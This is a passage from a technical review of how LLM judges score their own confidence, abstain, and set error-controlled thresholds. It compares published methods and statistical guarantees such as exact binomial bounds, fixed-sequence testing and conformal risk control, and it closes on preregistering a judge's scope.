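A high s(x) means high uncertainty, so the judge abstains above a threshold instead of below it. If the judge prefers A with probability 0.9 in both orders, s(x) is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If it gives 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in the other, p̄ is 0.6 and s(x) is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69.

With two possible verdicts, entropy rises exactly as max(p̄, 1 − p̄) falls, so both quantities give the same ranking of verdicts by confidence. Any improvement in AUROC therefore comes from averaging the judge's probabilities over the two presentation orders, not from using entropy.

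The score beat label probability in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.001 and 0.073. The gains were largest for Qwen2.5-14B, which rose from 0.704 to 0.777 on MT-Bench, while Llama-3.1-70B hardly gained. The gains may differ because some judges change their verdicts while confident more often than others. In Li and colleagues' experiments, averaging both orders raised the AUROC of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.817 to 0.905. Of the pairs on which Gemini changed its verdict when the order changed, 52% had a confidence of at least 0.9. For JEV, only 3 of 95 such pairs had a confidence that high, and averaging left its AUROC about the same (0.863 before, 0.858 after). A team can check how often its judge does this by running a few hundred pairs in both orders before paying for two calls per item.

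### Why do papers disagree about Simulated Annotators?

*SCOPE* also tested Simulated Annotators on two Qwen2.5 models, where it ranked verdicts worse than plain label probability did. On MT-Bench with Qwen2.5-14B, its AUROC was 0.600, against 0.777 for the entropy score. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested Simulated Annotators on other open models and got mixed results.

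| Tested by | Judge and data | Label probability (AUROC) | Simulated Annotators (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo, AlpacaEval | 0.642 | 0.723 |
| Jung and colleagues | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 0.457 | 0.632 |
| Badshah and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B, MT-Bench | 0.704 | 0.600 |
| Jin and colleagues | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 0.580 | 0.582 |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, HH-RLHF | 0.551 | 0.654 |
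| Jin and colleagues | Llama-3-70B, Chatbot Arena | 0.746 | 0.735 |

The results probably disagree partly because the papers use the same name for different methods. Jung and colleagues average probabilities, which can take any value. *SCOPE* uses the share of the five simulated annotators who agree with the majority. On a two-way choice that share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%, so there are many ties between right and wrong verdicts, which pull AUROC towards 0.5. *SCOPE* also draws its examples from a pool of 50 instead of giving each simulated annotator one real person's preferences, although the coin-flip experiment suggests that this matters less.

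The model's size doesn't explain the disagreement, since Mistral-7B is smaller than Qwen2.5-14B and gained a lot in the original experiments. In the two results for Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, Simulated Annotators performed fairly similarly, but label probability scored 0.457 in one and 0.580 in the other. Differences in the prompt or in the sample of items may have made the baseline unusually weak in the original paper. In the table, Simulated Annotators helps most where label probability is close to useless and does harm where label probability already ranks well. This pattern comes from only six rows, but it gives a team reason to measure label probability on its own data before making five calls.

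### Training a score to rank

Each of these scores comes from a fixed formula, whereas Jin and colleagues train a small neural network to produce the score. They reuse the annotators' examples but build a separate prompt from every possible subset of each annotator's five. Each prompt yields one probability, and the network turns the full list of probabilities into a score between 0 and 1.

Training uses pairs made up of one verdict that agreed with people and one that didn't. The network C makes a ranking error on a pair if

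C(right) < C(wrong) + γ,

where γ is a margin. The right verdict must therefore score higher by at least γ, and not merely come out ahead. A large margin gives a more robust ranking if the network can achieve it, but noisy labels may make that impossible. The training procedure therefore chooses γ as it goes along, by minimising

share of pairs with a ranking error + β · (size of the network's weights) / γ.

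The second term penalises small margins and large weights, both of which make it more likely that the ranking will fail on new data. β sets the strength of the penalty. (The network's own updates use a smooth version of the first term, since a count of errors has no useful gradient.)

With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the trained score had an AUROC of 0.706 on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.599 for label probability and 0.610 for Simulated Annotators. Training without the margin reduced this to 0.659. The trained score also ranked best on all the other combinations that Jin and colleagues report, and a thresholding procedure met its accuracy target more often when it used this score.

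Scoring one item this way takes 155 calls to the judge, because five annotators with five examples each give 155 subsets. The network also had about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset, while the fixed formulas had none. With that many labels, a team could probably also improve a score that needs fewer calls, for example by training on the two probabilities from the two orders.

### Current frontier judges

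Label probability and the entropy score as *SCOPE* computes it both require the model's token probabilities, which developers increasingly withhold. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic has never offered them for Claude, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. Stated confidence is therefore the only one of these measures available for many of the strongest judges.

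Stated confidence is now much better at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones. Li and colleagues asked each generative judge to state a probability for every allowed verdict. GPT-6 Astra's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.894 on RewardBench, 0.907 on JudgeBench, which consists of difficult correctness questions, and 0.831 on factual claims with the evidence supplied. In *SCOPE*, Qwen2.5-32B's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.477 on RewardBench. Some of the difference may come from the prompt, since *SCOPE* asked for a single confidence number, but the prompt probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap.

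Frontier judges still differ in how often they are confident when wrong. On JudgeBench, 25% of GPT-6's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would therefore accept most of Gemini's errors.

Calibration has improved less than ranking. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), where models answer questions and state their confidence, expected calibration error fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6. Hsiao had the same models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources and found no such improvement. With a plain prompt, calibration error was 8.4% for Sonnet 4 and 10.2% for Sonnet 4.6, and 8.0% for GPT-4o and 12.7% for the much newer GPT-5.4.

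Hsiao reduced these errors by adding to the prompt a warning that the judge has been consistently overconfident and an instruction to argue for "true", then for "false", and then decide. Together, these additions reduced the error to 9.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 9.1% to 3.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. The additions lowered the older models' accuracy, averaged over the two classes, by a mean of 1.8 points and raised the newer models' by 0.7. These figures don't show that the judges became better at ranking their own errors, because a judge could also improve its calibration by lowering all of its confidence scores.

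Measured calibration also depends on the reference labels. In a sample of 240 factual answers, JEV appeared better calibrated than GPT-6, with an ECE of 0.070 against 0.123. Li and colleagues then had people check the disputed labels and replaced 28 of them. ECE fell to 0.017 for JEV and 0.010 for GPT-6, which reversed the order. Some of GPT-6's apparent overconfidence was confidence in correct answers that the benchmark had marked wrong.

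Confidence also predicts errors less well on some kinds of input. JEV's AUROC was 0.839 for pairs written in the same style, but 0.764 when the worse response was the more elaborately written. On general responses with no evidence supplied, JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on whether the response was hallucinated only 54% to 56% of the time, though their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's AUROC on these responses was 0.498, so no confidence threshold would have helped. Excluding them from the judge's declared scope would have helped, so it is worth checking AUROC separately for each kind of input before relying on a threshold.

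### Agreement within a panel

Another way to get a score is to ask several judges and count how many agree. Judges trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. If nine judges were each right two times in three and erred independently, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 items. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, and then put the average correlation φ into a formula from survey sampling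 that gives the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation (φ) of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges (n_eff, 95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more judges with the same average correlation would not raise n_eff above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

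Agreement still works as a confidence score, though a limited one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. If it ruled only when all nine members agreed, its coverage would be 32% and its selective risk 9.1%. If the members' errors had been independent, the risk would have been about 0.02%. A user who needs a risk below 9% can't get it by raising the threshold, because nine out of nine is the highest possible score.

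Errors were only slightly less correlated between judges from different developers, averaging 0.39 compared with about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46. Ambiguous items don't fully explain the correlation, since n_eff was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, where the task is to choose between two responses.

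Newer judges also share errors. On the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 Astra made 24, and both were wrong on 15 pairs. If their errors were independent, they would have overlapped on about five. Returning a verdict only when the two agree would cover 80% of the pairs with a selective risk of 5.3%, not much below GPT-6 Astra's error rate of 6.9% when it judges all the pairs alone.

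A better way to build a panel is to choose each judge by what it adds to the ones already there. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses labelled examples to measure how much the squared error in predicting the reference label falls when a new judge's output is added to the information already used. The method leaves out a judge that adds almost nothing, even if it is accurate by itself. If a judge helps only on a particular kind of input, the method calls it only for that kind. On LLMBar, a set of preferences that includes deliberately misleading pairs, seven judges together were right 66.9% of the time and the best single judge 68.2%. A selected panel that called 3.5 judges per item on average reached 73.3%. On a large set of Chatbot Arena preferences, the method stopped at one judge, which did slightly better than all seven together.

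### A third verdict: "cannot decide"

A developer can train the judge to return "cannot decide" as one of its verdicts instead of computing a score. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) does this with a small text classifier that answers YES, NO or TBD. Most of the classifier's training data came from collections of sentence pairs, where YES meant that one sentence supported the other, NO that it contradicted it, and TBD that it did neither.

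The classifier was right on 82.6% of the test items, and TBD was its weakest class. If it is treated as a selective judge that abstains by returning TBD, it answered YES or NO on 68.8% of the 44,404 validation items and was wrong on 16.3% of those. About three in five of these errors were on items whose correct label was TBD. It answered YES or NO on 21% of the items on which it should have abstained, and 21% of its abstentions were on items with a definite answer.

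Chandrasekaran compares the learned label with a forced choice between YES and NO, which lowers the average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall for each class) from 0.825 to 0.495. This comparison is not very informative, because a model that cannot answer TBD must score zero on that class, which makes up a third of the average. Dropping the least confident 10% of the three-way model's answers raised the average on the remainder to 0.863, so a threshold was still useful on top of the learned label. Chandrasekaran does not compare the three-way model with a two-way classifier that abstains below a confidence threshold, at the same coverage.

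The two kinds of abstention also mean different things. TBD is a claim that the evidence doesn't settle the question, and a judge can get this wrong, as it can any other verdict. Given only the words "clever man, Bauerstein", the classifier answered NO to the statement that Bauerstein was old, with a probability of 0.715, although nothing in the text settles the question. A low confidence score is a prediction that the judge will make a mistake. A judge should abstain on a valid proof that is too hard for it to follow, but "cannot decide" would be the wrong label in this scheme, because the proof does settle the question. A learned third verdict suits tasks where missing evidence is common and people can label it reliably, such as checking claims against documents. It needs those labels in the training data, whereas a threshold can be added to a judge that can't be retrained.

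## How is a confidence threshold set so that the error rate is controlled?

The threshold for a judge's confidence score is normally chosen using a calibration set, a group of items with reference labels that are kept out of the final test. ("Calibration" has a different meaning here than in a "calibrated" score.) A lower threshold gives more coverage, but choosing the lowest one at which the judge's error rate on the calibration set is within the target, α, doesn't guarantee that the error rate on new items will be too.

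Jung and colleagues tried this with GPT-4-turbo on TL;DR, aiming for 90% agreement with people. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each with a different random split into 500 calibration items and a test set. Agreement on the test set reached 90% in only 47.5% of runs. A fixed threshold of 0.9, which would be right if the model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, met the target in 42.0% of runs. On Chatbot Arena, a fixed threshold of 0.85 met an 85% target in 0.1% of runs.

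An error rate on a calibration set is only an estimate. Suppose a threshold accepts 200 calibration items and its true selective risk is 12%. About 23% of the time, the threshold will produce 20 errors or fewer and appear to meet a 10% target. A team that tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes is more likely to be misled, because that threshold may well have passed by luck.

### An upper bound on the error rate

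A safer test asks for so few calibration errors that a true risk above α would be an unlikely explanation. Suppose a threshold accepts m calibration items and k of those verdicts are wrong. If the items are independent draws from the same source as future inputs, k follows a binomial distribution with m trials and error probability R, the true selective risk. The probability of seeing k errors or fewer is

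P(Bin(m, R) ≤ k) = Σ C(m, i) Rⁱ (1 − R)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k.

This probability falls as R rises. Let δ be the chance of missing the target that the user is willing to accept. The upper bound on the risk is the largest R for which a result this good still has a probability of at least δ:

R⁺ = max {R : P(Bin(m, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ}.

This is the exact binomial bound, or Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. For any one threshold, the true risk exceeds R⁺ only if the calibration set happens to contain unusually few errors, which has probability at most δ. The threshold passes if R⁺ ≤ α.

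With no errors at all, the sum reduces to (1 − R)ᵐ. The threshold then passes if (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ, and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.10, the right-hand side is 21.9, so the threshold has to accept at least 22 items. For α = δ = 0.05 it has to accept at least 59, and for α = 0.01 with δ = 0.05, at least 299. These figures count only accepted items, so a threshold with 10% coverage needs about 220 labelled items to accept 22.

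More accepted items leave room for some errors. With α = δ = 0.10, the allowance is as follows.

| Accepted items | 10% of them | Errors the bound allows | Error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5% |
| 200 | 20 | 14 | 7% |
| 400 | 40 | 31 | 7.75% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 87 | 8.7% |

With 200 accepted items, the threshold with a true risk of 12% now passes only about 1.5% of the time. The bound also sometimes rejects safe thresholds. At that sample size, a threshold with a true risk of 5% passes about 92% of the time, but one with a true risk of 8% passes only about 36% of the time. A small calibration set therefore reduces coverage, while the chance of missing the target stays below δ.

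### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The bound applies to one threshold chosen in advance. A team that tries 100 thresholds and keeps any that passes has up to 100 chances to accept one whose true error rate is too high. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 0.10 and 100 thresholds, each test must use 0.001. The smallest error-free sample that can pass then rises from 22 to 66, and the number of errors allowed in 200 accepted items falls from 14 to 7.

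Jung and colleagues considered this too conservative for a long list of thresholds and used fixed-sequence testing instead:

1. Before looking at any labels, list the thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. Compute R⁺ for the first threshold, using the whole of δ. If R⁺ is above α, stop.
3. Otherwise move to the next threshold and test it in the same way, again with the whole of δ.
4. Use the last threshold that passed before the first failure. If none passed, abstain on everything.

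It may seem odd that every test can use the whole of δ. But if any thresholds on the list are unsafe, one of them comes first. Nobody knows which one it is, but the list settles it before the labels come into play. The procedure stops at the first failure, so it can end on an unsafe threshold only by passing that one, and a single test lets it through with probability at most δ. (The proof in the paper's appendix skips this step. It establishes the bound for a fixed threshold and then applies it to the selected one.)

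The drawback of fixed-sequence testing is that it stops at the first threshold that fails. A team using Bonferroni can keep any threshold that passes, even if a stricter one failed. Fixed-sequence testing works best when risk rises steadily as the threshold loosens, which should happen if the score ranks verdicts well.

Enough calibration items also have to reach the first threshold on the list. Jung and colleagues suggest starting at a value such as 0.999. If only ten calibration items score that high, R⁺ is about 21% even when all ten verdicts are right. That exceeds a 10% target, so the procedure would stop there and the judge would never return a verdict.

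The minimum of 22 items is a poor place to start, because a single error fails the test. If the true risk among the highest scores is 3%, a first test on 22 items fails about half the time. A first test on 52 items allows two errors and passes about 80% of the time, and one on 100 items allows five and passes about 92% of the time. The team can choose a starting point by running the judge on separate unlabelled inputs, since the choice requires only the scores. Moving the starting point after seeing which verdicts were wrong would break the guarantee.

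### Results with language-model judges

Jung and colleagues set δ = 0.10, so at least 90% of runs should meet the target. Their full procedure uses up to three judges in turn, each with its own threshold and a third of δ, so the three chances of missing the target add up to at most δ. The table compares this procedure with choosing GPT-4-turbo's threshold from the calibration error rate alone. Auto-J is a smaller benchmark for judges that also allows ties.

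| Data and target agreement | Error rate alone: coverage | Error rate alone: runs on target | Full procedure: coverage | Full procedure: runs on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 90% | 57.7% | 47.5% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, 85% | 60.9% | 54.4% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, 80% | 42.9% | 56.5% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The full procedure met its target about as often as guaranteed, and coverage hardly changed. The comparison is not quite fair, since one side uses three judges and the other uses one. The success rates are also hard to reconcile with the average agreement, which was 85.8% on Chatbot Arena. Coverage of 63.2% means about 316 accepted calibration items, and with a 15% target the bound allows 38 errors among them, or 12%. Average agreement should then have been closer to 88%, and higher still because δ was split three ways. This is a reason not to rely on the exact figures,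 though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

In a follow-up from May 2026, Jin and colleagues applied the same framework to newer open judges, with a target of 85%, δ = 0.10 and 500 calibration items. Using their trained confidence score and a sequence of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, they met the target in 94.8% of runs on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena. They met it in 79.2% of runs on TL;DR and only 51.6% on HH-RLHF, a set of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. With a different set of three judges, they met the target in fewer than 90% of runs on all four datasets.

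Jin and colleagues blame the confidence scores. They say the guarantee depends on risk falling steadily as confidence rises, and that existing scores often break this pattern. A better score did help in their experiments, but something else must have contributed, because the guarantee of fixed-sequence testing doesn't depend on that pattern. If risk goes up and down along the list of thresholds, the procedure may stop early and lose coverage, but its chance of ending on an unsafe threshold is still at most δ.

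Noise in the test set is one possible explanation for the misses. A run counts as a success if measured agreement on the test items reaches the target, so a threshold whose true agreement meets the target can still miss it on a small sample. By a rough calculation, if the test set has as many accepted items as the calibration set, this noise could raise the share of runs that miss from 10% to about 18%. The test set would have to be tiny for noise to raise that share to 48%.

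Runs in which the judge abstains on everything might also explain part of the shortfall on HH-RLHF, if Jin and colleagues counted them as failures. Such runs do not violate the guarantee, but Jung and colleagues list one configuration with 0.0% coverage and a 0.0% success rate, which suggests that they counted empty runs as failures.

Neither explanation fits the worst result, in which the procedure used label probability as the score, covered 58.6% of HH-RLHF on average, and met the target in none of the 1,000 runs. A valid test can't miss the target in every run on random splits of one dataset, however badly the score ranks the cases. The most likely cause is that the code departed from the test. It may have kept searching after a threshold failed. The original formula rules this out, but the accompanying text describes stopping at "the last time" the bound is below the target, which could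 be read as the loosest threshold that passes anywhere on the list. A team can check its own code by running it on simulated verdicts with a known error rate before using it on real ones.

### A more generous rule

In *SCOPE*, Badshah and colleagues keep a running budget instead of computing a binomial bound. Each right verdict that the judge returns on the calibration set adds α to the budget, and each wrong one removes 1 − α. A threshold passes if the budget is at least 1. With k errors among m accepted items, the budget is α(m − k) − (1 − α)k = αm − k, so the rule is

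k ≤ αm − 1.

The procedure takes the loosest threshold that passes, even if some stricter ones fail. With 200 accepted items and α = 0.10, the budget rule allows 19 errors. The exact bound with δ = 0.10 allows 14, because at a true risk of 10% the probability of 14 or fewer errors is 0.093, which is below δ, while the probability of 15 or fewer is 0.143. A threshold with a true risk of 12% passes the budget rule about 16% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the exact bound. If there are no errors, the budget rule requires 10 accepted items and the exact bound requires 22.

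Badshah and colleagues tested the rule on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, using half for calibration and averaging over 1,000 random splits. With a target of 10%, average selective risk was between 9.7% and 9.9% in every case. Coverage varied widely:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
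| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

Stricter targets were expensive. At 5%, coverage on MT-Bench fell to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B.

In the paper's headline comparison, SCOPE returned up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a threshold chosen from the calibration error rate alone (24.6% against 10.2%, for Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench). The gain must come from SCOPE's better score and the slightly more accurate verdicts that go with it. SCOPE used the entropy score that averages both presentation orders, while the baseline used label probability. The budget rule can't explain the gain, because with the same verdicts and scores, every threshold that passes it also passes the baseline's simpler test, so the simpler test would always cover at least as much.

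### Controlling the average or controlling each run

The two rules aim at different guarantees. The exact bound with fixed-sequence testing gives a high-probability guarantee:

P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where λ̂ is the chosen threshold and the probability is over calibration sets. Badshah and colleagues aim to control an average:

E[wrong verdicts returned] / E[verdicts returned] ≤ α,

where the expectations run over calibration sets and new items together. A rule that gave a selective risk of 6% with half of all calibration sets and 14% with the other half would meet a 10% target on average, if coverage were the same in both. It would miss the target half the time.

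Keeping the average risk just below the target allows more coverage, but many individual runs can still exceed the target. For example, if the target is 10%, the average risk is 9.8%, and runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of one percentage point, about 42% of runs will exceed the target.

A platform that recalibrates hundreds of judges and cares about its overall error rate could reasonably choose the average guarantee. The high-probability guarantee better suits a team that labels one calibration set and relies on the threshold for months, because its results depend on that single set. Even then, with δ = 0.10, one calibration set in ten may produce a threshold whose risk exceeds the target, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far.

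### Does the average guarantee hold?

Selective risk can rise when the threshold gets stricter. If a judge returns 100 verdicts with 9 errors, and a stricter threshold removes 20 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, selective risk rises from 9% to 11.25%. This matters for the average guarantee because the standard proof for such rules, known as conformal risk control, requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. In the budget rule, the budget can move either way, shrinking when a stricter threshold drops a correct verdict and growing when it drops a wrong one.

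Badshah and colleagues don't mention this condition in their proof. They assume only that the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. The crucial step equates the expected loss on the new item at the chosen threshold with the expected average loss over the new item and all the calibration items at that threshold. Exchangeability would justify this if the threshold depended on all the items in the same way, but only the calibration items determined it. Because the rule picked a threshold at which those items had low loss, their average loss will tend to be lower than the new item's.

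The theorem can fail in a simple case. Suppose a judge's scores are pure noise and each verdict has a 12% chance of being wrong, whatever its score. Selective risk is then 12% at every threshold, so the judge can meet a 10% target only by abstaining on everything. But the budget rule accepts a threshold whenever the ten highest-scoring calibration verdicts are all right, so it accepts one in at least 28% of calibration sets. The verdicts the judge then returns have an average error rate of 12%. Any other rule that sometimes returns verdicts would also fail here. The high-probability guarantee still holds, because it allows unsafe thresholds as long as they are rare.

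With a score that ranks well, the damage is usually much smaller. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gave a bound in February that depends on how stable the chosen threshold is. Leave out one example at a time, and let K be the largest number of places in the confidence ranking by which the threshold moves. For the rule that takes the loosest threshold meeting the target on n calibration items, the bound adds to α a slack of

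2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1).

If α is 0.10, n is 1,000 and K averages 5, the slack is about 0.009. Suppose the running error rate is computed from the most confident verdict to the least. K is small when that rate rises past α quickly and stays above it, but large when the rate stays close to α, because one example can then move the threshold a long way.

The published result for selective accuracy understates this slack. The proof bounds a loss averaged over all inputs, including those on which the model abstains. Converting that loss into selective risk requires dividing by coverage, which the published result omits. At 50% coverage, the slack should be twice as large. The division matters most when a judge rarely returns a verdict, as in the example of the useless score.

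Angelopoulos tested the approach on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. Resampling the calibration data gave an estimated slack of 0.006. Average accuracy was slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above it when the error target was lowered by the slack. A high-probability method with δ = 0.10 was more conservative and classified fewer images. In practice the slack has to be estimated, as it was here, and Angelopoulos leaves a guarantee for the estimate to future work.

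*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, April 2026) bounds how far the expected loss can exceed its target when the threshold is chosen from a fixed list of M. It assumes that items are independent and that the last threshold on the list meets the target on average. With n calibration items, the excess is then at most of order √(log M / n), and the paper proves that it reaches this order for some distributions. With 100 thresholds, the bound is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration items and 1.8 points for 10,000. Because the bound covers the worst case, it is probably pessimistic for confidence thresholds, where neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items.

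To be safe, a team could lower its target by that excess. But for a selective judge, this correction requires a threshold whose error rate is already below the target by some margin. Abstaining on every case doesn't meet that requirement, because it leaves the budget at exactly zero.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, concluded that the standard finite-sample theorem does not apply to this kind of loss. They claim only that the average error rate approaches the target or falls below it as the calibration set grows without limit. Their rule also accepts a threshold only if every stricter threshold passes, which excludes thresholds that pass by chance after a stricter one has failed.

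In Lin and Dong's question-answering experiments, which had a target error rate of 15%, a threshold set from the calibration error rate alone missed the target in 61% to 72% of runs. A budget rule like the one in *SCOPE* missed it in 18% to 27%, and the exact bound in 1% to 3%. The budget rule answered about ten percentage points more of the questions than the exact bound. This ordering matches the theory, but the numbers are hard to trust. For their own rule on one dataset, Lin and Dong report an average error rate of 14.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and misses in 13% of runs, but a spread like that should produce misses in about a third. As written, their rule would also accept nothing unless several answers tied for the highest score, because a single right answer can't make up the required margin. Fixed-sequence testing has the same problem at the start.

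The guarantees compare as follows.

| Source | What it bounds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Selective risk, for at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets | Independent items; an order of thresholds fixed beforehand |
| Badshah and colleagues | Average selective risk, at α | Exchangeable items; a step in the proof that fails in general |
| Angelopoulos | Average loss, at α plus a slack | Exchangeable items; no tied scores; a good estimate of the slack |
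| Aldirawi and colleagues | Average loss, at α plus an excess | Independent items; a finite list of thresholds, with the last one safe on average |
| Lin and Dong | Average selective risk, in the limit | Independent items; coverage that does not shrink to zero |

All five also assume that later inputs resemble the calibration items and nobody changes the judge or its score after calibration. For a single judge with a few hundred labelled items, the exact bound with fixed-sequence testing has the firmest support. The budget rule is a sensible heuristic when the score ranks well and the average is what matters, but α is then a target that the rule does not guarantee.

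### Separate thresholds for "yes" and "no"

A judge can meet a limit on overall selective risk and still have a high error rate on one of its verdicts. Suppose it passes 180 answers and fails 20, and 6 of the passes and 8 of the fails are wrong. The 14 errors in 200 verdicts satisfy the exact bound at α = δ = 0.10, even though 40% of the answers the judge failed were good.

One remedy is to use two thresholds on the same score. In *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from MAPIE, a Python library for this kind of calibration, a judge gives each answer a probability of being hallucinated. The verdict is "not hallucinated" below the lower threshold and "hallucinated" above the upper one, and the judge abstains in between. The user sets a minimum precision (the share of verdicts that are right) for each of the two verdicts, and a maximum abstention rate. The library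 tests a small grid of threshold pairs and picks the pair with the fewest abstentions among those that pass.

The MAPIE example requires at least 85% precision on "not hallucinated", at least 80% on "hallucinated" and at most 20% abstention, all with 90% confidence. The library chose thresholds of 0.40 and 0.50. On the test data, the judge abstained on 8.1% of answers, and precision was 92.9% for "not hallucinated" and 87.3% for "hallucinated". When the thresholds were chosen from the calibration results alone, both were 0.40, so the judge never abstained, and precision on "hallucinated" was 80.6%, barely above the 80% minimum. MAPIE simulated the judge's scores, so these figures illustrate the method and not how well a real judge performs.

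Setting a separate threshold for each verdict takes more labels, because the sample-size rule applies to each verdict separately. If a team splits δ = 0.10 equally between the two verdicts, with a 10% error target for each, it needs at least 29 accepted items per verdict even if the judge makes no errors. When one verdict is rare, the team may have to label many hundreds of items to get that many.

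## How is a scope rule fixed beforehand and then tested?

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on every kind of input. A team that doesn't know this sorts 1,000 labelled verdicts into 20 groups of 50, by subject and language, and looks for the groups where the judge does best. The judge's accuracy in the best group will be about 90% by chance alone.

The number of errors in one group follows a binomial distribution with 50 trials and an error probability of 0.2. The average is 10 errors, and the chance of five or fewer is

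P(Bin(50, 0.2) ≤ 5) = 0.048.

The chance that all 20 groups have more than five errors is (1 − 0.048)²⁰, or 0.37. So 63% of the time, at least one group reaches 90%. The expected number of errors in the best group is

Σ P(Bin(50, 0.2) > k)²⁰ = 5.05, summed from k = 0 to 49,

which is an accuracy of 89.9%.

Choosing several groups doesn't solve the problem. If the team keeps every group that scores at least 84%, it will keep about six, with an average accuracy of 86.4%. On new items from those groups, the judge will be right 80% of the time. The team therefore has to choose the scope on some data and test it on other data.

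If the team wrote down its 20 groups before seeing any labels, it could use the Bonferroni correction instead. With a 20% ceiling on errors and δ = 0.10, the exact binomial bound lets a single group of 50 pass with up to five errors. The correction divides δ by 20, which lowers the limit to two errors. The search over 45,000 pairs of conditions described earlier would need such a large correction that even a group of 50 with no errors would fail.

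Teams also choose prompts, models and rules for discarding bad outputs. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment that differed in such choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Someone who reported only one version could have supported either conclusion.

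### Four sets of data

A selective judge can need four separate sets of labelled data.

| Data | What the team does with it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Trains the judge, writes its prompt and picks the examples in the prompt |
| Scope data | Compares kinds of input and chooses the scope rule |
| Calibration set | Sets the confidence threshold for inputs that are in scope |
| Final test set | Runs the frozen judge and rule once |

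The team should choose the scope before the threshold, because changing the scope later would change the inputs the threshold applies to and void its guarantee. A judge with a declared scope and no threshold doesn't need a calibration set. When there is a threshold, the exact bound already limits the selective risk, but a final test can still reveal a bug or a difference between the calibration items and the inputs the judge will receive in use.

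Randomly assigning items to the four sets can put near-copies of an item in different sets. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) advises splitting the data by whatever the claim is meant to generalize to. A claim about new question templates requires keeping whole templates out of development, and a claim about next year requires testing on later data. If five systems have answered the same question, all five answers should go into the same set. Otherwise, a judge could do well on the final test because the team had tuned the judge's prompt on the same questions.

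The final test estimates the judge's accuracy on the groups the team chose. Those may not be the judge's best groups, since luck influenced the choice.

### What the declaration fixes

Before anyone opens the final test set, the team writes a dated declaration, which scientists call a preregistration. For a selective judge it should fix the following:

1. The scope rule, in enough detail to decide every input, including inputs with missing fields.
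2. The judge's exact version, full prompt, settings and number of retries.
3. The source of the reference labels, and what happens when labellers disagree.
4. The metric, and what counts as one observation.
5. The minimum coverage.
6. The pass mark, such as an upper bound on selective risk of 10% with δ = 0.10.
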